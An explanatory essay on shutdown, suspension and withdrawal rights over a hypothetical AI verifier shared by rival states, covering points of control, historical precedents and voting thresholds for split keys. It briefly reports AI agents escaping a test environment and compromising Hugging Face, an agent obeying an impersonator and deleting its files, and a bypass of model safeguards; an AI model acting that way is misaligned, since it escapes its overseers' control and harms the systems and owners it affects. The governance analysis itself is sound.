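# Who may switch off a verification system shared by rival states: shutdown, suspension and withdrawal rights

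## What a shared verifier is and what it means to stop one

A shared verifier is an AI system, with its data feeds and staff, that rival states jointly rely on to judge whether each of them keeps an agreement. The agreements at issue would limit AI development, for example by capping the computing power a state may use to train a single model. No shared verifier exists, and the leading AI powers have no agreement for one to check. Researchers have published designs for many of the parts, and in 2026 heads of government began to list verification among their aims for AI.

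States that built a shared verifier would have to decide who may pause it, who may switch it off, and how a state can withdraw. Those decisions depend on what the verifier is for.

### Why rivals would want one

A state that limits its AI development loses ground if a rival secretly continues. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, argue that states may refuse such limits unless they can check each other. But checking involves examining code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), which governments and companies guard. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance leaves them less secure.

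Human inspectors make the tradeoff worse because they notice and remember more than they came to see, which software need not do. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a method in which both sides read a program in advance, one state runs it on its own private data, and the rival receives only the result, with proof that the right program ran on the right data. The secrecy also protects the checking side, because a test of whether a model can help build biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a state that sees the test beforehand can train its model to pass.

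That argument concerns ordinary code. The case for putting an AI system between the two sides is that large data centres produce more records than inspectors can read, and a state that means to cheat will disguise forbidden training as permitted work. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours international limits on AI, suggests that AI could classify what chips are doing, or test a rival's model, without leaking sensitive data. One system that both sides have vetted also has an advantage over two national ones, because each national system would need its own access to the rival's secrets and neither would convince the other side.

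Both parties can read ordinary code down to the byte, as Harack points out, but nobody can yet read a large AI model that way. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, rates current techniques as inadequate for verifying the inner workings of the most advanced systems to another party. Rivals who used an AI verifier would therefore depend on something that neither could fully inspect. This is a large part of why each would want some power to stop it.

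### The nearest proposals

Harack, Trager and colleagues come closest to a full design. Their scheme needs narrow-purpose verification hardware in each state's data centres and a separate, neutral data centre that both sides oversee and have checked for themselves. While a state trains or runs a model, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix what the data were without revealing them. The state later brings the underlying data to the neutral data centre, where software confirms that the data match the commitments, runs the agreed tests, and releases only the results. The design is meant to work even if states can spread training across many small sites and put the models to secret military use.

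The same team judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their answer for detecting AI emergencies after five years is only "maybe", and they expect verification of detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to stay limited.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into six largely independent layers. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, either taps on the traffic between chips or sensors that measure things like power draw. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, fully built, could verify compliance alone. The people-based layers could start soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Many of the devices for the technical layers do not exist yet, and a state could probably get round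 those layers until engineers solve a long list of open problems.

Some of the groundwork exists. Harack reports a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. The method is related to confidential computing, a commercial technology that shields data while a chip processes it. Harack thinks confidential computing is good enough for commercial models but doubts that it would survive a serious attack by the United States or China. Experts disagree widely about what would survive one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates for hardware-based verification between states, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

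These are designs for equipment and procedures. A shared verifier would add an AI system that reads the evidence and reaches a verdict. It also differs from the agents in *Treaty-Following AI*, which would refuse orders that breach a treaty but would not judge whether a rival had breached it.

### Where governments stand

Diplomacy is further behind than engineering, and recent talks between the US and China have not limited how either country trains its models. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported for the Associated Press that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange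 practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on his speech, also notes that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. By Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

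The signers of the Paris Call of 9 November 2026 put verification among the areas where they want immediate results (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). AI developers promised fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control". The declaration creates no joint verifier. Even if it did, the shutdown promise would settle little about who could stop it, because a shared verifier is meant to be outside any single signer's control. The Dutch list includes nine governments, but not the United States or China. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a complaint by the French group CeSIA that the text lacks teeth.

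Two weeks later, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wanted the framework within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so responsibility for the deadline will pass to his successor. The talks would provide a diplomatic setting for a shared verifier, though Guterres did not propose creating one.

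### States A, B and C

In a hypothetical case, two rival states, A and B, sign a treaty that bars both from training an AI model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Both declare their large data centres. Devices at those sites record the chips' locations, logged work, power use and the amount of data passing between them, which is roughly the evidence that MIRI lists. The devices send encrypted records to a third state, C, where the verifier compares them. The verifier also re-runs a sample of the declared work on hardware that both sides trust, and issues a monthly verdict of compliant, in breach or undetermined for each party. A joint commission of officials from A and B supervises the verifier.

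C is the host state, meaning that part of the verifier runs on its territory or under its law. A and B are the parties because the cap binds them but not C.

Stopping a shared verifier could mean stopping the model, the data feeds or the legal mandate, and the consequences differ a good deal.

Technicians in C can stop the model by cutting power to its servers or revoking its permission to run. The verdicts then stop, but the devices in A and B keep recording, so a restarted model, or human analysts with enough time, can go through the backlog and work out what happened in the meantime.

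A can stop the data feeds from its own sites by unplugging the devices. The model keeps running and still assesses B, but it gets no new evidence about A, and nobody can recreate the missing records later. Suppose A has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and reach the treaty's cap in just under three days, so any longer gap is enough to conceal a forbidden run. One method that Baker and colleagues describe checks whether a state's declared computing adds up to the total its chips should have done, and this check doesn't work if records are missing. Cutting the feeds can therefore be worse for B than switching off the model, even though it looks milder because the verifier stays on.

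The mandate is the authority that gives a verdict legal weight. Part of it comes from the treaty, which creates the verifier and gives its staff access to the data centres, and part from the law of C, which lets the system operate there. A and B could together revoke the treaty's part, and a court or parliament in C could remove the other part without asking either of them. The servers might still be running afterwards, but their output would have no legal weight.

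### Shutdown, suspension and withdrawal

The right to stop a verifier is separate from the switches that stop it. Shutdown means switching the verifier off for all parties. Suppose engineers discover that somebody has altered the model so that it overlooks training in B's data centres. The commission orders C to switch it off, and from that day neither A nor B receives verdicts on the other.

Suspension is a temporary halt to verification, or to one party's part in it, while the agreement stays in force. For example, B might suspect that a device at one sensitive site is leaking secrets and halt the feed from that site for two weeks while engineers from both sides take the device apart. B must still obey the cap during those two weeks. Whether B may halt the feed depends on the treaty. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own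 right. Under such an agreement, halting the feed would be a breach unless B had a right to suspend.

Withdrawal is a party's lawful exit from the agreement, which ends its duty to be verified. The notice period is the time between a party's announcement that it is leaving and the date its withdrawal takes effect. If the notice period is six months and A announces its withdrawal in January, A must keep its feeds running and stay under the cap until July. Treaties differ on what reasons a state must give for leaving. Under a supreme-interests clause, it must cite extraordinary events that endanger it.

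These rights are separate, and either the verifier or the treaty can end without the other. When the commission shuts the verifier down, the cap still binds A and B, because the treaty sets the limit and the verifier only checks it. Some checking also continues, since satellites, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies do not depend on servers in C. But the parties lose confidence, and a limit that neither side can check well may not last long in practice, whatever its legal status, because A will not obey it forever if it believes that B is cheating.

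One party's exit also does not have to switch the verifier off for the others. Suppose another state, D, has accepted the cap. When A leaves, B and D still want to watch each other, and C can disconnect A's feeds and leave the rest alone. With only two parties there is less to preserve, but B would still want verdicts on A throughout the notice period and the old records kept safe after it. If the drafters make the verifier's existence depend on full membership, they give every member the power to shut it down by leaving, probably without meaning to.

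### Blackmail and the system nobody can stop

Whoever can stop the verifier can use that power to extract concessions. A could tell B that it will order a shutdown next month unless B lifts its tariffs. The threat is credible if A expects to suffer less than B from the loss of monitoring, perhaps because A has better satellites or is closer to the breakthrough that the treaty forbids. As long as A keeps the power to order a shutdown, it can collect concessions every few months and may never carry out the threat.

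Taking the switch away creates the opposite danger. Suppose a software fault or an intruder makes the verifier report month after month that A is in breach, and the treaty lets B impose penalties based on those reports. A can see that the reports are wrong but cannot stop them. This is a failed stop, meaning a shutdown that was needed but did not happen. A false stop is a shutdown that should not have happened, such as one A orders to punish B over tariffs.

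A rule that prevents one of these errors tends to make the other more likely. If A and B can each order a shutdown alone, a faulty verifier will not run for long, but either state can use the order as a threat. If the order needs both states' consent, neither can threaten the other with it. But if a faulty verifier's false reports favor B, B can refuse to sign or demand concessions in return for its signature, so blackmail is still possible. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action that runs through verification equipment, as a guard against abuse. That is sensible for penalties, but requiring it for stop orders would make failed stops more likely.

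At the Bridgetown summit, the Prime Minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to an AI company's models in an emergency. Her case is simpler because, as allAfrica's report shows, she was talking about a product that her country buys. Barbados would stop its own use and suffer most of the harm itself. When A stops a shared verifier, much of the harm falls on B because it can no longer see what A is doing.

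However, reducing one danger need not increase the other by the same amount. Standby monitoring, meaning separate checks that work while the verifier is off, reduces what B loses in a shutdown. This makes A's threat less valuable and both states more willing to switch off a verifier that has gone wrong.

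## Finding out who can already stop the system

Before the drafters divide up any rights, they need to list who can already stop the verifier. Even if they reserve the right of shutdown to the joint commission, C's government will still be able to cut the power to the building. If A has a similar way to stop the verifier and B does not, a rule that both must agree to a shutdown will restrain B far more than A.

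Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop*, an article on the law on interrupting AI systems, that many actors share control over AI agents, so stopping them at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. A verifier similarly depends on outsiders. Someone owns the building, someone else makes the chips, a company may have trained the model, and the parties themselves run the data centres that supply the evidence.

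The drafters should find out who holds each of these points, how fast it takes effect, whether the other states would notice, and what would reduce the dependence on it. Speed matters because A's chips can finish a forbidden training run in just under three days.

### Territory and power supply

As the host government, C can send in police, close the road to the servers or cut their electricity. Batteries and diesel generators typically keep a data centre running for a day or two, or longer if fuel trucks can get through. A and B would notice a blackout as soon as the verifier's routine signals stopped, but they might not know at first whether C had cut the power deliberately or suffered a power failure.

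Egypt used its control of territory in May 1967 to end the work of the UN Emergency Force (UNEF). The lightly armed peacekeeping force had entered Egypt in November 1956, after Israel, Britain and France invaded. It then watched the line between Egypt and Israel and kept a post at Sharm el Sheikh, on the Strait of Tiran. UNEF was a buffer rather than a verifier, but like a verification system, it worked on one rival's territory while the other rival relied on it.

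The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the withdrawal* (1967) describes the events almost hour by hour. On the evening of 16 May, an Egyptian brigadier handed the force's commander, General Rikhye, a letter asking him to pull his troops back from the border. Rikhye replied that he took such orders only from the UN Secretary-General, U Thant. Egyptian soldiers moved up anyway, occupying a UN observation post at El Sabha on 17 May and forcing sentries out of others on 18 May. The sentries had no mandate to resist. Egypt's formal request for withdrawal reached U Thant at noon New York time on 18 May, and he agreed to it about seven hours later.

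The peacekeepers took much longer to leave. The force was about 3,400 strong in mid-May. The first troops left on 29 May, but nearly all of the force except the Canadians was still there when war broke out on 5 June. Fifteen peacekeepers died in the fighting, and the last of the force left on 17 June. By U Thant's account, UNEF had stopped working as a buffer on 16 May, two days before he received any request. A verifier could likewise still have its staff and running servers in place after the host's police have taken control of what goes in and out.

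Egypt also had the legal right to withdraw its consent, and U Thant found no UN document that limited that right. In 1956 his predecessor, Dag Hammarskjöld, had tried to get Egypt to accept that its consent would last until the force had finished its task. Egypt refused, and the two sides settled for a promise of good faith. In a private memo, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)* (1957), Hammarskjöld wrote that Egypt plainly had the right and that the only problem was whether to limit it. Israel's representative had warned the General Assembly in November 1956 that Egypt could build up its army behind the force and dismiss the force when ready.

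U Thant doubted that a stronger legal position would have helped much. Two of the governments that supplied troops quickly told him they were pulling out, and he thought the UN could not have kept the force supplied against Egypt's will. In a paper circulated to the Security Council that May, he wrote that such forces depend on a host's cooperation and goodwill as well as its consent. He was answering critics who accused him of giving in too fast, so he had reason to stress that he had no choice. His chronology supports him on the main point, because Egyptian soldiers already held some of the posts when the request arrived, but it doesn't show that a few more days of diplomacy would have been useless. Some governments wanted him to negotiate further, and an advisory committee could have asked for a General Assembly meeting but never did.

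In 1957 the General Assembly wanted the UN Emergency Force (UNEF) on both sides of the armistice line between Egypt and Israel. Egypt could then have expelled only some of the units, but Israel refused to have the force on its territory, and refused again when U Thant raised the idea on 18 May 1967. A verifier could get similar protection from a second site in another country, with a copy of the model and the same encrypted records, ready to take over within hours. Extra fuel at the first site would only delay a shutdown, because police who can enter the building can also turn off the generators.

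### Chips and cloud provider

If the verifier runs on rented computers, the cloud company can suspend its account in minutes, and the reason need not be political. Perez recounts that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face rightly stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. A cloud company's security team could make the same kind of decision about a verifier by mistake, because a machine that receives a constant flow of encrypted data from two rival powers looks suspicious. The commission can deal with this by briefing the company and agreeing with it that nobody will cut the connection before calling a named official.

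Owning the computers instead of renting them removes the landlord's power to stop the system, but not the manufacturer's. Chips built for confidential computing use certificates issued by the manufacturer to prove what software they are running. If the manufacturer revoked the certificates, the chips would keep running and the model would keep producing verdicts, but B could no longer confirm that the agreed program had produced them. B would then have little reason to believe a verdict that cleared A. Stopping the system this way would take hours. A and B would see the failed checks, but anyone who looked only at whether the servers were on would think the system was working normally.

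A manufacturer can also withhold spare parts and security updates. Over the following months, the verifier would develop more faults and return more verdicts of "undetermined", and outsiders could easily blame ordinary supply problems.

The commission could buy its chips outright, store spares, and keep its own copy of the data needed to check certificates, so that it does not depend on a live service run by the manufacturer. Buying from two manufacturers helps only if they answer to different governments, which may be hard to arrange because few companies make the most advanced AI chips. A verifier that re-runs only a sample of the declared work might work with older chips, which would widen the choice of manufacturers.

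### The law that binds the provider

A government can also stop an AI system by giving an order to the company that runs it. The United States did this on 12 June 2026 to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

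The order, an export-control directive from the Commerce Department, required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. According to Perez, the company could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. He cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026) reported the block shortly after eleven that night. Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available.

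The company said the government had given it no specific details of the security concern, but it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic said publicly that it was complying but disagreed with the order, which it believed was a misunderstanding. According to Perez's summary, it argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do comparable things. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the bypass, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order. The government has not published the directive or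 stated its legal basis.

The Associated Press (2026) called the order the most significant US step so far to restrict access to advanced AI models. The order concerned a commercial product, and a government might hesitate to do the same to a system it had promised a rival it would maintain. But suppose the shared verifier used a model that a company in A hosted on its own servers. A's government could order the company to cut off foreign nationals, including all of B's officials and most of the staff in C, and the verifier could be off by that evening. A could say that it had given a lawful order to one of its own companies for reasons it could not disclose, and B could not check whether those reasons were real.

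After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to consider whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality. Such controls are sensible for a commercial product, because the next such order would disrupt fewer customers, but they would be dangerous in a shared verifier. A could order the company to cut off B's officials while A's own officials went on reading the verdicts about B. Without the controls, the order would cut off A's access too, which gives A some reason not to issue it.

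The more reliable protection is to put a full copy of the model in C, on machines with no connection to the company. An order to the company could then stop updates and technical help, but not the model. However, the company would have to hand over its weights, and A's government would have to allow the export. An openly published model avoids both problems, but lets either party study it at length for ways to fool it.

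The parties could also promise in the treaty never to apply export controls to the verifier. An order imposing them would then breach the treaty, but the promise would not slow the order down. Governments can exert pressure without an order, too. Perez notes that in the same month OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model, under protest, because the US government asked it to. A copy in C does not protect the verifier's mandate either. C's courts could suspend the mandate, and a veto could end it if it needed periodic renewal by the Security Council.

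### Data feeds

Each party controls the data feeds from its own territory and can cut them immediately. In August 2019, Russia may have cut feeds to the network that monitors for nuclear explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) collects the network's data from more than 300 monitoring facilities, but the host countries operate them. About 80 of the stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and seven of those were in Russia.

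On 8 August an explosion during a weapons test near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people and released radioactive material. The two nearest particle stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on 10 August, as a CTBTO spokeswoman confirmed in a Reuters report carried by The Fiji Times. Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August, and a fifth station, Peleduy, also stopped transmitting. Webb (2019), *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, reports that only two of the seven stations were transmitting by 13 August.

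Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) reported that Peleduy and Bilibino were back online by 20 August and were sending the readings from the missing days. The other three were still off. On 21 August, when Dubna and Kirov had sent no data for eleven days, Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) described them as disconnected.

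Russian officials first told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". On 20 August, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said instead that sending the data was voluntary for every country and that the organisation's mandate did not cover the development of weapons. A CTBTO spokesperson told ABC News that he was right that sending the data was voluntary. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, so the network runs provisionally. An agreement in force since 2006 gives the CTBTO legal authority to work on the stations in Russia, but the right to install and service a station does not help when the operator stops transmitting.

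The timing of the outages casts suspicion on Russia. The University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* lists when the radioactive cloud should have reached each station, according to a simulation published by the CTBTO's head. It was due at Dubna on 10 August, at Kirov on 11 August and at Zalesovo on 13 August, so all three stations stopped sending data before the cloud arrived or soon afterwards. Russia's Defence Ministry ran both the stations and the missile test, as Meduza points out, and the readings could have revealed how the missile's engine worked. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack 2019) reports a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other.

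That calculation rules out separate accidents, but not a single fault in equipment that the stations shared. Bilibino also fits the concealment explanation less well, because it is in the Far East, a long way from the explosion. The CTBTO's head thanked the Russian operators for their "excellent cooperation" when the two stations came back. Deliberate silence is still more likely, because a shared fault would have had to match the path of the cloud by chance. But nobody outside Russia could prove it at the time, and a state that cuts a feed to a shared verifier can expect similar doubt about whether it acted deliberately.

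A could complete three consecutive forbidden training runs in eleven days. To make cutting the connection less useful, the devices in A's data centres should store their records and sign them cryptographically, so that A cannot alter them before sending them late. The devices should also have two separate transmission routes, perhaps a cable and a satellite link, because a claim of network trouble is less believable when both fail together. The treaty should also make transmission compulsory, which would remove Ryabkov's argument.

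If A unplugs the device, these measures fail and B has to rely on standby monitoring, such as satellite images of the cooling equipment. Evidence also emerged despite Russia's silence when its own weather service later published a list of isotopes from a nearby city. Pollack took the isotopes as confirmation that nuclear fission had been involved.

### Inspectors' visas

Someone has to repair the devices and check their seals. A and B decide who may enter their territory to do this, and C decides who may come to work at the verifier. A government can weaken verification by refusing visas, even while every machine keeps running. Iran has weakened nuclear verification by limiting which inspectors it accepts. The governments that supply the staff have a similar power because they can call their people home, as some of UNEF's contributors decided to do in 1967.

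How quickly A can stop the system by delaying visas depends on how long the devices stay trustworthy without a visit. If an engineer must check the seals every 90 days, a week's delay does no harm, but if A keeps delaying for three months, B can no longer be sure the devices are intact. B might be slow to object, because each delay looks like paperwork and A can always find something wrong with an application.

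The parties could issue long-term visas in advance to an agreed list of inspectors, and make the list longer than they need so that a few refusals do little damage. Some inspectors could live near the sites. Engineers could design the devices to go longer between visits, which would reduce the effect of any refusal and wouldn't need anyone's consent.

### The inventory for A, B and C

Suppose that the verifier rents space in a commercial data centre in C, and that C imports part of its electricity from B. The chips come from a manufacturer in A. The model also comes from A, and C's technicians reach it over a connection to the company's servers.

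| Point of control | Who holds it | How fast it acts | Would the others notice? | What would reduce the dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | C | Minutes to hours | Yes, at once | A second site under another host |
| Power supply | C; B in part, through its exports | Minutes without backup, a day or two with it | Yes, but the cause may be unclear | Stored fuel, other suppliers, a second site |
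| Cloud provider | A company in C | Minutes | Yes, at once | Machines that the commission owns |
| Chip certificates | The manufacturer in A | Hours | Yes, if they check the proofs | The commission's own copy of the checking data |
| Spare parts and updates | The manufacturer in A | Months | Slowly; it looks like supply trouble | Stored spares, a second manufacturer under another government |
| Law that binds the model's provider | A's government | Hours | Yes, but the reason may stay secret | A full copy of the model in C that works offline |
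| Data feeds | A and B, each for its own sites | At once | They would see the silence but not its cause | Signed local records, two routes out, standby monitoring |
| Inspectors' visas | A, B and C; also the states that supply staff | Weeks to months | Slowly; it looks like paperwork | Visas issued in advance, spare inspectors, longer service intervals |

In this example, A can stop the whole verifier within hours through the company that provides the model. B can't do the same by cutting off electricity, because C has generators and may find another supply. The arrangement therefore heavily favours A, even though the servers are on neutral ground. Moving the model onto machines in C would correct most of the imbalance, and B should insist on this before discussing voting rules.

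Choosing a neutral host, C, mostly moves the problem to another country. C is not competing with A or B, so it has less to gain from stopping the verifier at a critical moment than Egypt did in 1967, when it was both the host and one of the two rivals. But the feeds still start in A and B, whichever country is the host. C gains power over the building, and A and B may both be able to put pressure on C. A small country that trades heavily with one of the rivals may be neutral in law but easy to coerce. If A threatens C's exports until C finds a safety fault in the data centre, B will see a decision by C and may never learn about the threat.

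The drafters can make that pressure less effective by adding a second host, E, that depends on different trading partners. A would then have to coerce two governments at once, and the coercion would be harder to hide. But two copies of the verifier are also harder to switch off than one. If the commission discovers tampering with the model, its shutdown order has to take effect in both countries, and a reluctant government in either could keep a corrupted verifier running.

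## Choosing who may order a stop

Once the model runs on machines in C, neither A nor B can switch the verifier off through a supplier, but they still need an agreed way to switch it off. Perez argues that the law behind any such power has to settle what can technically be stopped, who may order the stop, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. Listing the points of control answers the first question. The other three are harder to settle between rivals. A verdict against A may mean that A is cheating or that the verifier has gone wrong, and each side will trust its own experts to say which.

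Existing law offers little to copy. Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international declarations, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding stop requirement, but only three, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system that is already running. None of the forty fully specifies how several actors should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may restart.

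Some of the gaps would do more damage in a treaty. Under Korean law, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown, but the law creates no body to carry it out, and Perez doubts the power could meet a real emergency. The EU's AI Act largely lets the business using a high-risk system judge whether a risk requires it to suspend use. If a treaty let each party judge its own grounds for a stop, A could stop the verifier whenever it expected a verdict against it.

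### The candidates

The simplest rule lets any party order a shutdown alone. A party can then stop a faulty verifier quickly, but some stops will be malicious. Railways have this problem with alarms that any passenger can reach. Perez cites a British train company that counted 219 malicious uses in one year. A switch that everyone can reach can also go unused. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. In a treaty with thirty members, each might similarly wait for another to order the stop and take the blame for cutting off the others' verification.

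If all parties must agree to a stop, B can keep a faulty verifier running by refusing. Unanimity therefore suits decisions that are not urgent, such as replacing the verifier with a better one. When A and B are the only parties, a majority rule is the same as unanimity, because a majority of two is two. In a larger treaty, it favours the side with more allies. If A can count on two allies among five members, it can order a shutdown at any time, so B would be unwise to join.

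A neutral body, such as a panel of engineers from states outside the treaty, has no stake in the verdict. A and B can still bribe or threaten its members, and members who depend on the goodwill of both states may put off a decision that will anger one of them. A and B could choose the panel by striking names from a long list until only people acceptable to both remain. This would remove open partisans, but probably also anyone known for being decisive.

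The verifier's technical staff will usually see a fault first. California lets any refinery employee recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, and lets the operator in charge of the unit order one. But people close to the machine can still misread a fault. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators received several high-pressure alarms and blamed a familiar problem with liquid collecting in the pipes. The actual cause was a toxic release, which killed four workers.

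Staff in C might also hesitate to shut down, on their own authority, a system that two great powers use for verification. Their power to stop the system should cover faults they can measure against a limit set in advance, such as a change in the model's weights since the commission approved them. They should not have to decide alone whether a verdict is fair.

### Splitting the key

A rule that requires several approvals does little if one technician can ignore it. Engineers deal with this by splitting the key among several people or bodies, so that the servers carry out an order only if enough of these keyholders have approved it. In one method, each keyholder signs the order digitally and the servers count the valid signatures.

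Another method divides a single secret code among keyholders. The code is the height at which a straight line on a graph crosses the vertical axis, and each of three keyholders gets a different point on the line, away from that axis. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the code. One keyholder alone learns nothing about the code, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. Real systems use arithmetic in which numbers wrap round at a fixed limit, and they replace the line with a more complicated curve when three or more keyholders must take part.

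Signatures are probably better for a verifier because they show who ordered the stop. Either method is much safer than a system that obeys anyone who sounds authorised. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrator rights to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

A rule that only counts approvals treats all keyholders alike, which rivals may not accept. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons 1990), written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, imagines a treaty that requires approval from two members of a Russian control team and two members of an American one. Extra approvals from one team could not replace missing approvals from the other. Requiring two people from each team protects against one bribed or mistaken official, but not against a government's policy, because both officials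 take orders from the same government.

Simmons also described keys that do not work, even if the holders pool all of them, until someone sends a further piece of information. That information determines which action the keys can unlock. The commission could therefore hand out keys once, in calm times, and use them later for either a pause or a shutdown.

Requiring more keyholders for a shutdown order is not necessarily more cautious, because a missing key leaves a possibly corrupted verifier running. With nuclear weapons, which also use split keys, a missing key leaves the weapon locked, which is usually the safer result.

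A stop rule sets how many keyholders, and which ones, must agree to a shutdown. Drafters could instead write a run rule, which sets how many must keep giving permission for the verifier to run. If *m* of *n* keyholders withhold permission, *n* − *m* permissions remain, and the verifier stops when that number falls below the required number, *r*. The smallest group that can stop it therefore has *n* − *r* + 1 members. With five keyholders and three permissions required, any three can stop the verifier. If all five permissions are required, any one keyholder can stop it, so a clause that requires consensus to keep the verifier running gives each keyholder the power to shut it down alone.

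Stop rules and run rules also differ when a keyholder doesn't answer. Silence helps keep the verifier on under a stop rule, but helps turn it off under a run rule with permissions that expire.

### What the threshold changes

Suppose three keyholders judge independently. To use illustrative figures, each has a 0.10 probability of calling for a stop when there is no good reason for one, and a 0.20 probability of refusing a stop when one is necessary.

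If one vote is enough, a false stop occurs unless all three keyholders judge correctly, so its probability is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. A failed stop occurs only if all three refuse, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. Requiring two votes lowers false stops to 2.8% and raises failed stops to 10.4%. Requiring all three lowers false stops to 0.1%, but 48.8% of necessary stops fail. With only two keyholders, a one-vote rule gives 19% false stops and 4% failed stops, and a two-vote rule gives 1% false stops and 36% failed stops.

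The best threshold depends on how often a stop is necessary and on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose three keyholders consider 1,000 possible stops, of which 100 are necessary. The one-vote rule produces about 244 false stops and one failed stop. The two-vote rule produces about 25 false stops and 10 failed ones, and the three-vote rule about one false stop and 49 failed ones. The two-vote rule does the least total harm as long as a failed stop is between about 0.6 and 23 times as harmful as a false one. This wide range favours a middle threshold when nobody can estimate the harm reliably. With two keyholders there is no middle threshold, and the one-vote rule does less harm than the two-vote rule only if a failed stop is more than about five times as harmful as a false one.

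The refusal rate of 0.20 may be much too optimistic. Pilots are supposed to break off an unstable approach to landing and go round again, but Perez reports that they do so only about 3% of the time. If each keyholder refused 97% of necessary stops, even the one-vote rule would fail 91% of the time. Governments that had spent years negotiating a verifier might be reluctant to admit that it was broken, unless it had falsely accused them.

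### When the keyholders are rivals

These calculations multiply probabilities, which is correct only if one keyholder's mistakes are unrelated to another's. That assumption fails for A and B as soon as the verifier reports a violation by one of them. If it reports a violation by A, A wants it off and B wants it on, whether or not the report is true. Their votes then reflect their interests and carry almost no information about the machine.

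In the extreme case, A, the accused party, always calls for a stop and B always refuses. If they are the only keyholders, a one-vote rule lets A escape every accusation, while a two-vote rule leaves A with no protection against a false one. Adding a neutral keyholder and requiring two votes is better, but the votes of A and B then cancel out, so the neutral keyholder decides alone. With the same error rates as before, 10% of the stops that A demands without good reason go ahead and 20% of necessary stops fail. Bringing these figures back down to 2.8% and 10.4% takes three neutral keyholders and a rule of three votes out of five. A supplies one of the three votes, and two of the neutral keyholders must supply the others.

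| Keyholders | Votes needed | False stops, independent votes | Failed stops, independent votes | False stops, A and B vote by interest | Failed stops, A and B vote by interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 19% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| A and B | 2 | 1% | 36% | 0% | 100% |
| A, B and one neutral | 1 | 27.1% | 0.8% | 100% | 0% |
| A, B and one neutral | 2 | 2.8% | 10.4% | 10% | 20% |
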